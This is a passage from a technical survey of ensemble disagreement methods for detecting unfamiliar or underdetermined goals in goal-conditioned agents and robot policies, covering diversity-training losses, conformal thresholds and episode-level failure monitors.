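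On CIFAR-10, Dwaracherla and colleagues compared ensembles of 100 members with and without priors. Both did about equally well on single predictions, but priors greatly improved joint predictions. When they corrupted some of the labels, priors had almost no effect in ensembles of ten, possibly because small random image networks were poor priors for that problem.

*Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) reports a test with a goal-conditioned agent. The agent moves around a grid with four coloured doors, and its goal is to open the door of a given colour. It learned from a fixed dataset, recorded by a policy that was expert at most tasks but always failed at some, such as opening doors in the north wall. At the start of each test, the agent rejected a set number of colours, then attempted one of the rest. The table gives the average reward for different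 ways of choosing which colours to reject.

| Method | Smallest grids | Largest grids |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| Ensemble with priors, 3 members | 8.69 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble with priors, 15 members | 10.50 | 6.09 |
| Ensemble with priors, 35 members | 10.58 | 6.53 |
| Random network distillation | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| Random network distillation with a prior mechanism | 10.41 | 5.64 |

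Disagreement clearly helped the agent avoid goals it had not learned to reach. Plain random network distillation, the novelty score also tried with GOAT, did worse than random choice. Most combinations of goal and grid appeared in the data, so novelty at the start was a poor guide. The data lacked examples of what would happen further along the route if the agent tried something better than the recorded behaviour.

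The experiment doesn't include an ensemble without priors, so it can't show how much of the gain the priors caused. Reward is also an indirect measure of detection, since an ensemble may choose better actions as well as better goals.

The number of members mattered more here than in GOAT, perhaps partly because the values from only three members can easily agree by chance, making a goal look certain. If the members' values follow a normal distribution, a variance estimated from n members has a relative standard deviation of √(2/(n − 1)), which is 100% for three members, 38% for 15 and 24% for 35.

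Prior functions are not cheap. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) calls Bootstrapped DQN with priors highly effective but notes that it needs a full set of trained networks and a prior network for each. Zanger and colleagues propose a cheaper method, UVU, which also relies on a fixed random network, g. They invent rewards for which g is the correct value function:

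r = g(s,a,z) − γ g(s′,a′,z),

where z is the goal and a′ is the policy's next action. A second network learns values from these rewards through Bellman updates. If the data cover the policy's whole route it can recover g, and if the route leaves the data an error remains, which serves as the uncertainty score. The Bellman updates are important. As *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, networks that simply copy random functions at each state are likely to lose their errors too quickly, and they ignore uncertainty about the states ahead.

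UVU scored 10.54 on the smallest grids and 6.72 on the largest, about as well as an ensemble of 35 members. In infinitely wide networks, half its expected squared error equals the variance of an ensemble whose members differ only in their starting weights. In that limit, UVU would therefore also miss any unfamiliar goal on which the members of such an ensemble mistakenly agree.

### Learning from other members' experience

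Diversity can also make individual ensemble members perform worse when they gather their own data. In a typical design, ten members take turns controlling the agent and pool their experience, so each generates only a tenth of the data it learns from. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (Lin, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) compared such members with agents trained alone on the same amount of data. Individual members did worse in most of 55 Atari games and in three of four simulated control tasks. Letting the members vote or averaging their actions often, but not always, made up for the loss.

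To find the cause, the researchers trained pairs of agents on identical data, with one agent controlling 90% of the episodes and the other 10%. The agent that controlled 10% did much worse, which suggests that the problem was learning from behaviour unlike its own. A larger memory of past experience helped in some control tasks but mostly did not help in the Atari games tested. Using fewer members or sharing more layers improved the members' individual performance but made their votes less varied.

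Weak members could also make a detector less reliable, because they may disagree about familiar goals that they have learned badly. Developers can avoid much of this problem by having one policy do all the acting and using the ensemble only to estimate that policy's values, as in Value Disagreement Sampling. The problem also matters less for agents trained on a fixed dataset, because even a single agent then learns entirely from recorded behaviour.

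Lin and colleagues reduced the loss by training each member to predict the other members' values as an extra task. This improved performance, but it might make the members' internal representations more alike, which is undesirable in a detector.

### Ensembles of large pretrained models

Few developers can afford to pretrain a large robot model several times. The alternative that takes the least compute is to keep one pretrained model and copy only its last layers. According to Zhou and colleagues, ensembles built this way bring smaller and less consistent benefits than full ensembles, and they sometimes perform worse than a single model under distribution shift.

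Fine-tuning the whole model several times allows more variety, though Zhou and colleagues note that fine-tuning is much less sensitive to randomness and hyperparameters than training from scratch. Velocity-field disagreement uses pairs of robot policies fine-tuned this way, and their success with most changed instructions suggests that even this limited variety is useful.

A third option is to add a small model with different pretraining. Zhou and colleagues paired large image classifiers with much smaller "sidekicks", in one example a model with 89 million parameters and one with 9 million. With only 10 to 20% more computation, a weighted average of the two models' predictions improved both accuracy and uncertainty estimates. They did not use disagreement between the models as a warning. A detector that did so would have to look for more disagreement than the small model's lower accuracy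 explains. For example, if the large model is right in 90% of familiar cases and the small one in 72%, they must disagree in at least 18% of those cases.

Pretraining members differently may help if one base model represents two goals as the same and another distinguishes them. It is less likely to help when the problem comes from fine-tuning data that all members share. This was probably the case for the three robot models that Li, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned without negated instructions.

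## Training members to disagree on unlabelled goals

Random differences between members reveal an ambiguous goal only if they happen to affect how the members interpret it. Developers can instead train the members to disagree by adding a loss term that pushes their answers apart on unlabelled inputs, while still requiring each member to fit the labelled data. For a goal-conditioned agent, an unlabelled input is a state and a goal without a demonstration or reward. These inputs are easy to collect, since instructions that users have typed or photographs of rearranged tables would be enough.

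### Two ways to reward disagreement

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, propose D-BAT, which trains members one after another. The first member trains in the ordinary way. If the choice is between turning left and turning right, the second member minimizes

labelled loss + α × average of −log[p₁(right) p₂(left) + p₁(left) p₂(right)],

where the average is over the unlabelled inputs and α sets the strength of the push. The expression in square brackets is the probability that the two members turn different ways.

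In the two-feature example, colour and place always match in the labelled data. Suppose the first member uses only colour, so it turns right for a red goal on the left. If the second member turns right there with probability 0.9, its penalty is −log 0.1, or 2.30. The penalty falls to 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and to 0.11 at 0.1, so training pushes the second member towards a left turn. The labelled goals still require w₁ + w₂ = 1, and an output of −1 for the red goal on the left requires w₁ − w₂ = −1. Together these give w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, so the second member uses only place. For that goal, the first member outputs 1 and the second outputs −1. Pagliardini and colleagues prove a similar result for two binary features, provided the unlabelled inputs include the conflicting combinations.

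The example assumes that answers stay between −1 and 1. Without that limit, weights of −1 and 2 would also fit the labelled goals, and their answer of −3 would increase the disagreement further. A value function has no such natural limit, so a developer would have to cap the reward for disagreement.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, object to rewarding plain opposition. A classifier and its exact opposite disagree about everything, yet both rely on the same features. Their method, DivDis, rewards statistical independence instead. It trains all the members at once, as separate output heads on a shared network, and minimizes

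Σ labelled loss + λ₁ Σ I(fᵢ; fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ KL(pᵢ‖p).

The second term is the mutual information between each pair of heads, or how much one head's answer reveals about the other's across the unlabelled set. A head would also be independent of the others if it gave every unlabelled input the same answer, so the third term keeps each head's mix of answers, pᵢ, close to an expected mix, p.

The two methods need different unlabelled goals. Suppose one member goes by colour and the other by place.

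| Unlabelled goal | By colour | By place |
|---|---|---|
| Red, on the right | Right | Right |
| Red, on the left | Right | Left |
| Blue, on the right | Left | Right |
| Blue, on the left | Left | Left |

If all four goals are equally common in the unlabelled set, one member's turn doesn't help predict the other's, so their mutual information is zero, which is ideal for DivDis. D-BAT would also push the members to disagree on the first and last goals, where the labelled data require them to agree. An unlabelled set with only the two middle goals is ideal for D-BAT, but the members' answers are then always opposite. Their mutual information is therefore 1 bit, and DivDis penalizes this pair as heavily as two identical members. Pagliardini and colleagues cite such a case as evidence that mutual information is the wrong measure of diversity, although it works better than D-BAT's measure on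 the balanced set.

### Results with images

Both methods can find a feature that ordinary ensembles miss. In the photographs Lee and colleagues used, every labelled waterbird was in front of water and every labelled landbird was in front of land, while the unlabelled photographs included all four combinations of bird and background. On the hardest combination, accuracy was 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two and 82.4% for the better of two DivDis heads. The better member of the ordinary ensemble reached only 36.0%, because neither member had learned to rely on the bird.

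DivDis chooses between heads using labels for the images on which they disagree most, 16 by default. One label was enough in another task, where each image joined a digit to a picture of a car or truck. An agent could similarly respond to disagreement by asking a person which of two readings of a goal is correct.

Pagliardini and colleagues varied how closely the unlabelled images resembled the test images. In the first two tasks below, a digit always matched the picture beneath it in the labelled data, but not in the test data. The third task is tumour detection, tested on images from a new hospital. The figures show the accuracy of a single model, which for D-BAT is the better of two members.

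| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled images like the test | D-BAT, unlabelled images unlike the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit and vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tumour detection | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

In the digit-and-vehicle task, the less similar set paired digits with pictures such as frogs and cats, and using it removed about two-thirds of the gain. The tumour detector kept most of its gain with unlabelled images from a different hospital, perhaps because hospitals differ from one another in similar ways.

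These experiments measured accuracy, but D-BAT also made ensembles less confident on unfamiliar images. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four models on five categories of CIFAR-10 photographs, used the other five categories as unlabelled data, and tested on photographs from a different collection. Ordinary ensembles often gave their chosen category a probability above 0.9, while D-BAT ensembles mostly stayed below 0.7. Accuracy on the familiar categories was 91.2% with D-BAT and 92.0% without it. The researchers compared histograms but did not report AUROC. The unlabelled and test photographs both showed everyday objects and animals, so the experiment doesn't show how D-BAT would handle a very different kind of novelty.

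### Choosing the unlabelled goals

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, tested how much the choice of unlabelled data matters by varying the share of unlabelled images on which the proxy and the intended feature agree. As in the table of coloured goals, D-BAT did best when the two always conflicted and DivDis when they agreed half the time. At other shares, each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy. If the proxy and the intended feature agree on every unlabelled input, neither method can separate them. A developer who doesn't know that the butter's position is a proxy has no easy way to check this share.

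The best unlabelled set also depends on the network, because D-BAT starts from whatever shortcut the first member learns. Benoit and colleagues built two unlabelled sets, each of which contradicted the preferred shortcut of one architecture. A simple fully connected network reached 89.2% accuracy with one set and 55.4% with the other, while a convolutional network reached 56.7% and 77.0%. (Chance was 50%.)

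Adding members did not solve these problems. On the bird photographs, with an architecture that was only second best for the task, D-BAT's accuracy was 57.1% with two, three, four or five members. Disagreement alone may never lead to the right answer. For example, if there are two unlabelled goals and the correct turn is right for both, three members could answer right–left, left–right and left–left. Any two of them differ on at least one goal, yet none is correct on both. Benoit and colleagues prove more generally that for n unlabelled inputs with two possible answers, there are 2n − 1 members such that any two agree on at most half the inputs and none is more than 50% accurate. Useful members therefore also need an inductive bias towards sensible readings.

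Disagreement can raise a useful alarm even when every member is wrong, but the alarm can fail in a way that accuracy tests may not reveal. Suppose all the demonstrations come from a laboratory and all the unlabelled goals from people's homes. The second member can then learn to agree with the first in the laboratory and contradict it in homes. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which arises when the two datasets are easier to tell apart than the features are to learn. They found it more likely with large models, which was one reason their best values of α ranged from 1 down to 0.000001. Such an ensemble would raise an alarm for every request in a home, even for tasks the robot has practised thousands of times. A plain classifier trained to recognize homes would raise the same alarms, so any test of the method should include one for comparison.

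Harmless rewordings cause a similar problem. If the unlabelled instructions contain 90 rewordings such as "grab the butter" and 10 negations, D-BAT's loss rewards the members for disagreeing on nine times as many rewordings as negations. The members may still agree on the rewordings if the network's bias already leads it to treat "grab" and "pick up" as synonyms. Otherwise, training will teach them to disagree about a difference that has no effect on the task. Leaving the rewordings out would help, but the developer would have to know which changes matter, and could then record demonstrations for some of those changes instead.

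In CoinRun, levels with a moved coin, like those Armstrong and colleagues used, would be ideal unlabelled data, but someone has to encounter or imagine that situation before the ensemble can be trained on it.

### Diversify and Conquer

*Diversify & Conquer* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2023) applies the idea to an agent that learns to reach goals. Its method, D2C, trains several classifier heads to agree on states the agent has visited and to differ elsewhere, then uses the results to choose practice goals. The agent receives a few examples of places it should eventually reach, but no reward from the environment and no map.

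The heads take a state s and a goal g, and estimate whether s is the goal. For each g, training combines three terms:

1. Visited states get the label 0.
2. The goal itself, with a little random noise added, gets the label 1.
3. States drawn uniformly from the whole state space get no label, and the loss penalizes mutual information between the heads' answers there, as in DivDis.

With uniform sampling, the developer doesn't have to collect unlabelled data and only needs to know the limits of the space, such as the width and length of a maze. Some sampled points lie inside walls, but this is harmless because D2C only picks practice goals from places the agent has already reached.

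The score p(s;g) is the average of the heads' outputs. It is near 0 for well-explored states and near 1 at the goal. If one head outputs 0 and the other 1, the score is 0.5. D2C picks visited states whose scores are closest to the goal's. If the goal's score is 1, it picks the state with the lowest −log p(s;g). For states with scores of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.45, this value is 3.9, 2.3 and 0.8, so the agent would practise reaching the third. High scores tend to occur at the edge of the explored region, where there are few examples labelled 0. As the agent explores, the region grows until it includes the desired places.

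When there are several desired places, D2C matches each one with a different practice goal to minimize the total cost. This works only if the heads take the goal as an input. Otherwise, a state near any desired place would score close to 1, and an agent that had reached one corner of the maze could keep practising there and neglect the others. The score also replaces the missing reward, so the agent's reward increases as it approaches places that the heads score as similar to its goal.

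Cho and colleagues tested D2C in three mazes, a maze with a simulated four-legged robot, and two tasks in which a robot arm had to move a peg past a wall. Each task had two to four desired places. They compared D2C with six other ways of choosing practice goals, including Value Disagreement Sampling, over five random seeds. D2C was the only method that consistently reached the desired places, and some of the others never succeeded in certain tasks. One of the other methods used straight-line distance and chose unsuitable goals when walls blocked the way. Another concentrated on one distant region at the expense of the rest. Cho and colleagues report learning curves for distance and success but no table of final success rates.

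This is strong evidence for D2C as a whole, but weaker evidence for disagreement in particular. Value Disagreement Sampling does not target particular places, so it was solving a broader problem. D2C also had its own denser reward, while all but one of its rivals learned from a sparse one. When Cho and colleagues replaced D2C's reward with a sparse one, performance dropped in the pushing task. Removing the choice of practice goals hurt more in the spiral maze. Changing the number of heads or the weight of the disagreement term made little difference except at extreme values. Adding the agent's value estimates to the selection rule didn't help.

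D2C would need changes before it could detect unfamiliar goals. Training labels every goal as an example of itself, so all the heads output 1 when s and g are the same, even for a place the agent has never visited. A detector could instead give the heads the requested place as the state and some other place as the goal. The heads should agree on 0 if the agent has visited the requested place and may differ if it hasn't. This would test whether the place is familiar, but not whether the agent has ever travelled there from its current position.

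Two independent heads could also miss many unfamiliar states. If each independently outputs 1 for half of the unvisited states and 0 for the rest, their outputs match on half of those states. Their average score is 0.5 both when one outputs 0 and the other 1 and when both output 0.5, so a detector should use the spread between their outputs instead.

The uniform sampling is hard to extend to goals other than positions. A random point in a maze is a plausible goal, but random pixels look nothing like a table and random words rarely form an instruction. Cho and colleagues say that D2C would be hard to scale to images for a different reason: it adds small noise to the goal during training.

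### Penalties that need no unlabelled data

Another approach is to make members respond differently to small changes in inputs they have already seen. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, do this for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. Their Q-functions agree on the recorded actions, so any disagreement about a nearby action comes from differences in slope. For a step of size k in direction w,

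Var(Qᵢ(s, a + kw)) ≈ k² wᵀ Var(∇Qᵢ) w,

where ∇Qᵢ is the gradient of member i's value with respect to the action. Suppose an action has two numbers and two members have gradients of (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Raising the second number by 0.1 changes their values by 0.06 and −0.06, which creates disagreement. Raising the first number by 0.1 adds 0.08 to both, so they still agree.

The method, EDAC, penalizes the average inner product between members' gradients after scaling each gradient to length 1. In the example, the inner product is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. Training could lower it to −1 by turning the gradients to (0, 1) and (0, −1), but the members would still agree about changes to the first number. The penalty increases the total variance over all directions, which takes less computation than finding the variance in the direction where it is smallest. Having more members makes a direction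 with no variance less likely.

On 18 simulated walking and running tasks, EDAC scored 85.2 on average, compared with 84.5 for a similar ensemble without the penalty and 73.7 for the previous best method. Its main advantage was that it needed a smaller ensemble. In the tasks with a one-legged hopping robot, EDAC needed fewer than 50 members, while the ordinary ensemble needed 200 to 500. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the penalty with better uncertainty estimates and more reliable policies. However, the benchmark scores measure only performance, and the agents had no goal input. All members also learn from the same target, the lowest estimate in the ensemble, and this kind of sharing prevents disagreement about later states from reaching the starting state.

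A developer could apply the same penalty to the gradient with respect to the goal. In the two-feature example, that gradient is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂). Weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1) both fit the labelled goals and have an inner product of 0, so the penalty would help separate colour from place without any unlabelled goals.

Penalizing similar gradients has worked less well in deep networks. Lee and colleagues tested an existing method of this kind on the bird photographs, with gradients computed on a network's internal features. It reached 33.4% on the hardest combination, slightly below the ordinary ensemble's 34.8%. Pagliardini and colleagues also got poor results from it and suggest that networks can have perpendicular gradients and still use the same information. Both tests used only two heads, whereas the original method used up to 96.

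Repulsive ensembles push members apart during training according to how similar they are. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (D'Angelo and Fortuin, 2021) measures similarity with exp(−d²/h), where d is the distance between two members and h sets the range of the repulsion. With the right form of repulsion, the members approach samples from the correct Bayesian posterior as their number grows. The distance can be measured between the members' weights or their outputs on a batch of training inputs. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) lists internal features and input gradients as further options.

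In the two-feature example, only repulsion between weights helps. Members can move apart along the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 without doing worse on the labelled goals, which changes their answers for the red goal on the left. Repulsion between outputs on the training goals changes both weights equally, which leaves those answers unchanged. In deep networks, very different weights can produce the same function, so pushing members' weights apart doesn't guarantee that they will disagree. On small test problems, D'Angelo and Fortuin found that repulsion between weights missed much of the uncertainty away from the data, while repulsion between outputs captured it.

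Their tests on real images gave mixed results. The table compares the AUROCs of an ordinary ensemble and one trained with the simplest form of output repulsion at detecting unfamiliar images. Entropy is the uncertainty of the members' averaged prediction.

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Score | Ordinary | Repulsive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing and digits | Disagreement | 0.975 | 0.980 |
| Clothing and digits | Entropy | 0.958 | 0.971 |
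| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | Disagreement | 0.736 | 0.758 |
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | Entropy | 0.843 | 0.791 |

Repulsion made disagreement a better detector both times, but only slightly. On the harder pair, the entropy of the ordinary ensemble was still the best score in the table, so a developer who switched to repulsion and kept using entropy would have had a worse detector.

### When diversity costs accuracy

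In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 ensembles of image classifiers with four terms that encouraged or discouraged diversity. Encouraging diversity improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 70.2% when diversity was encouraged most strongly.

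Their explanation is that large networks are confident and correct about most inputs, and disagreement on those inputs is not useful. Suppose four members each give the right category a probability of 0.99. If training pushes one of them down to 0.5, the average falls to 0.87 and the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.14. The diversity terms could not target only the inputs that the ensemble would otherwise get wrong, and most of the predictions that became more diverse had been correct in ordinary ensembles.

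Training for disagreement may harm value functions less. If the true value is 10, members that estimate 9 and 11 still average 10. Abe and colleagues found that large ensembles predicting numbers could benefit from diversity, but they also cite concurrent work by Jeffares and colleagues in which one of the four terms produced degenerate solutions even on this kind of task.

The terms in this study acted on the training inputs, where D-BAT and DivDis train members to agree. Abe and colleagues note that earlier work had reported substantial gains with large networks only for methods that used additional data. D-BAT's small loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 suggests that moving the disagreement to separate inputs avoids much of the harm. Developers can also protect the agent's performance by letting the first, ordinarily trained D-BAT member choose every action and using the others only for the alarm.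 A weak second member would cause false alarms on familiar goals but would not make the agent worse at reaching them when no alarm sounds.

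## From a disagreement score to an alarm

To turn a disagreement score into an alarm, a developer chooses a threshold above which the agent stops. Developers usually measure the scores of familiar goals and set the threshold near the top of that range, which limits how often the agent stops on a familiar goal. The alarm's usefulness also depends on how rare unfamiliar goals are and on what the agent does after stopping.

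### Setting the threshold

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that turn almost any score into a decision with a known error rate. To apply it here, a developer collects n familiar goals that were not used to train the ensemble, computes their disagreement scores and sorts them. For a false-alarm limit of α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 199 goals and a limit of 5%, k = 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the agent stops whenever a new goal scores above the 190th smallest of these scores.

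If the next goal is familiar and comes from the same source as the calibration goals, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. The top ten places trigger an alarm, so the chance of a false alarm is 10/200, or 5%. This holds regardless of how the scores are distributed or how good the ensemble is, but it requires calibration goals that the ensemble's members haven't trained on. Members learn to agree on the goals they train on, so using those goals for calibration would make the threshold too low and false alarms too frequent.

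The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets a developer could have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that a developer has only one such set, which may give a higher rate. With 199 goals and no tied scores, about 46% of calibration sets give a true false-alarm rate above 5%, and about 10% give a rate above 7%. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes how to choose a stricter threshold that keeps the rate within the limit with a chosen probability. Setting the threshold at the 194th smallest score would keep the rate within 5% for about 94% of calibration sets, but the detector would miss more unfamiliar goals.

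The calculation uses no unfamiliar goals, so it can't limit how many the detector misses. A detector that returned a random number regardless of the goal would also meet the 5% limit, but it would catch only 5% of unfamiliar goals. An ensemble could do even worse if a shared bias made its members agree more on unfamiliar goals than on familiar ones, as the BERT runs did on passive sentences. The limit also applies only to goals like those used for calibration. If engineers wrote the calibration instructions and customers phrase theirs differently, the robot may stop for far more than 5% of requests, even ones it could carry out.

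### How many alarms are right

Suppose 1 goal in 100 is unfamiliar, and the detector flags 90% of unfamiliar goals and 5% of familiar ones. Out of 10,000 goals, it would flag 90 unfamiliar ones and 495 familiar ones.

| | Goals | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 90 |
| Familiar | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 585 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are correct. If 10% of goals were unfamiliar, two-thirds of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would raise the share of correct alarms from 15% to 65% if the detector still caught 90% of unfamiliar goals, but a stricter threshold usually catches fewer.

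Robot tests show the same effect. Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, tested a monitor called accel that warns when a robot policy is likely to fail. The last column below follows from their counts and a false-alarm rate of about 10%.

| Policy and simulated tasks | Failures | Successes | Failures flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
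| π₀.₅, LIBERO | 58 | 1,878 | 85% | 21% |
| SmolVLA, RoboCasa kitchens | 259 | 478 | 77% | 81% |

The monitor caught a larger share of failures on LIBERO, but its alarms there were much less likely to be right because π₀.₅ rarely failed.

An operator who receives many goals at once can limit the share of alarms that are false. Each goal gets a p-value of (1 + c)/(n + 1), where c is how many of the n calibration scores are at least as high as the goal's own score. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of all m goals, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most kq/m, and flags the k goals with the smallest p-values. Here q is the acceptable share of false alarms. The p-values all depend on the same calibration set, but Bates and colleagues prove that the share of false alarms still stays at or below q on average.

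The procedure needs many calibration goals when unfamiliar goals are rare. With 199 calibration goals, the smallest possible p-value is 1/200, or 0.005. For a batch of 1,000 goals and q = 10%, the procedure can flag k goals only if the kth smallest p-value is at most k/10,000, so it flags either no goals or at least 50. If only ten goals in the batch are unfamiliar, it will almost always flag none.

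### Scores over a whole episode

An agent that checks its score at every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If the chance of a false alarm is 5% at each of 50 independent steps, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. Scores at neighbouring steps tend to be similar, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%.

Calibrating on whole episodes solves this problem. The developer runs the agent on 199 familiar goals, records the highest score in each episode and sets the threshold at the 190th smallest of these scores. An episode triggers an alarm only if its highest score exceeds the threshold, so the 5% limit applies to the whole episode. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives a guarantee of this kind for successful episodes. The VFD failure detector of Römer and colleagues also uses the highest score in each episode,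 with a limit of about 10% for each task.

An earlier monitor, FIPER, shows how much the choice matters. It raises an alarm only if the robot's observations look unfamiliar and its possible next actions are also widely scattered. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) tested it on five tasks with three kinds of threshold, averaging the results over false-alarm limits from 1% to 10%.

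| Threshold | Failures flagged | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated separately at each time step | 91% | 35% |
| Varies over time, calibrated on whole episodes | 72% | 16% |
| Constant, calibrated on episode maxima | 59% | 13% |

Calibrating on whole episodes cut false alarms by more than half, but they still exceeded the limit. One likely reason is that the tests included altered scenes absent from the calibration episodes. The researchers also used the same episodes to train part of the monitor and to calibrate it.

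Neither the average nor the maximum is always the best way to combine an episode's scores. Suppose a failed episode scores 0.1 for 280 steps and 0.9 for 20, while a successful one scores 0.2 throughout. Their averages are about 0.15 and 0.2, so the successful episode wrongly gets the higher score. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this problem in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* when predicting failures of OpenVLA, a robot model, from the entropy of its action probabilities. On LIBERO-10, averaging over the whole episode gave an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Averaging over each 70-step window and taking the highest result gave 0.70. Taking the single highest step did worse than averaging over the whole episode, because successful episodes also contain brief, harmless spikes.

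Römer, Kobras and colleagues found that adding up all past scores detected failures late, mostly because failed episodes last longer. Rao and colleagues instead add up the amount by which each score exceeds its normal level plus a margin, and never let the total fall below zero. The total drops back after a brief spike, but a small, lasting rise eventually triggers the alarm.

Some monitors, such as the one in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), vary the threshold over the episode because normal scores change over time. This works poorly late in long episodes. A successful episode ends when the robot finishes the task, but a failed one usually continues until time runs out. In eight simulated tests by Rao and colleagues, between 26% and 55% of failed episodes outlasted the longest successful calibration episode, so there was no real data for setting a threshold for their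 final steps.

### Refusing, asking or handing over

Suppose that 15% of alarms are correct, that an agent ignoring an alarm misreads every unfamiliar goal, and that a misread goal takes 30 minutes to fix. Ignoring an alarm then wastes 0.15 × 30 = 4.5 minutes on average. Answering a question takes the user one minute, and doing the task after the agent refuses takes them ten. Asking is therefore the best choice, and refusing is worse than ignoring the alarm. If a misread goal takes five hours to fix, ignoring an alarm wastes 45 minutes on average, so refusing becomes better than ignoring it.

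Asking the user a question helps only if the answer resolves the problem. A user can tell the agent which of two cups they meant, but an explanation won't help an agent that understands the request but lacks the skill. In that case a person or a more capable policy has to take over, as in the handovers that Keller and colleagues simulated. A disagreement score doesn't distinguish these cases, since ensemble members may disagree about what a request means or how to carry it out.

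Refusing makes the most sense when a goal is impossible. *VLN-NF* (2026) gives navigation agents a "not found" answer for when the requested object is absent from the place named in the instruction. Adding this option alone can make an agent give up too early. *RationalVLA* (2025) trains a robot model to reject defective instructions. This kind of training needs examples of bad requests, which *VLN-NF* creates by replacing the object in a valid instruction with a plausible one that isn't there.

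The best response also depends on how likely the agent is to succeed, which a disagreement score does not directly measure. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, estimate this likelihood from the probabilities a single policy gives to its chosen actions. Averaging the estimate over several rewordings of the instruction reduced calibration error by more than 20% on average. The estimates were often most reliable after the robot had made some progress, which is a reason to check again after the first move.

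### Detectors that need no ensemble

Random network distillation, which GOAT's developers tried in place of disagreement, trains a predictor network to copy a fixed random network and uses the predictor's error as the novelty score. In the two-feature example, suppose the fixed network has weights of 0.8 for colour and −0.5 for place, and the predictor starts with weights of zero. The fixed network outputs 0.3 for the red goal on the right, and training raises both predictor weights to 0.15 so that the predictor also outputs 0.3. For the red goal on the left, the fixed network outputs 1.3 and the predictor outputs 0. The error of 1.3 marks the goal as unfamiliar without any information about which way the agent should turn.

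*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for infinitely wide networks, this score has the same relation to a deep ensemble's variance as the UVU score does. In that limit, the score would miss the same goals as the ensemble.

Networks of ordinary width also learn which features to use, so the two methods can give different results. Ensemble members may learn to ignore "do not", while a random network that takes the instruction as input still responds to those words. But the random network may respond just as strongly to a harmless synonym, and it can miss uncertainty further along a familiar-looking route, as it probably did in the test with coloured doors.

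A feature-distance detector stores the policy's embeddings of its training inputs and measures how far a new embedding is from the nearest one, or from the nearest cluster. Keller and colleagues' kernel-variance heads refine this idea. A feature-distance detector can flag a new input even if all ensemble members choose the same wrong action, but it also flags changes that don't affect the task. In the FIPER tests, a detector based on clusters flagged about 98% of failures and 76% of successes. A disagreement detector can avoid flagging a harmless change if the members all respond correctly, and it can flag an underdetermined goal whose embedding is close to familiar ones.

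Developers can also train a classifier to recognize states outside the data. Kobanda, Radji and colleagues (2025) do this in *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning*, for agents that learn to cross mazes from recorded trajectories. The recordings contain only reachable states, so the method creates artificial examples of unreachable ones. It takes two recorded states, s₁ and s₂, and computes

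(1 − u)s₁ + us₂ and (1 + v)s₁ − vs₂,

where u and v are random numbers between 0 and 1. These formulas give a point between the two states and a point beyond s₁. The classifier learns to output 1 for recorded states and 0 for artificial ones. Some artificial points fall in open corridors, so training gives the recorded states more weight until the classifier accepts nearly all of them.

The planner uses the classifier to keep its landmarks inside the maze. Without it, many landmarks drifted outside, where they could create impossible routes. The full method succeeded in 92% and 99% of attempts in two giant-maze tests, compared with 68% and 50% for the best alternative. Maps of the classifier's output closely followed the maze walls, but the researchers reported no detection rates.

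A classifier like this could flag a point inside a wall even if every ensemble member agrees on its value. But it scores one state at a time, so it would accept both the kitchen and the attic without detecting that the robot has never travelled from one to the other. Ensemble members might disagree about that trip. The artificial examples also work better for positions than for images, because a blend of two photographs looks like a double exposure, which the classifier can easily recognize without learning which goals are possible.

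### Monitoring a robot as it acts

The accel monitor works with policies that use flow matching, and it needs only one policy and almost no extra computation. An ideal policy moves from the initial random numbers to the action in a straight line at constant speed if only one action is plausible, but the path tends to bend if several are. The score is the total change in velocity divided by the average speed.

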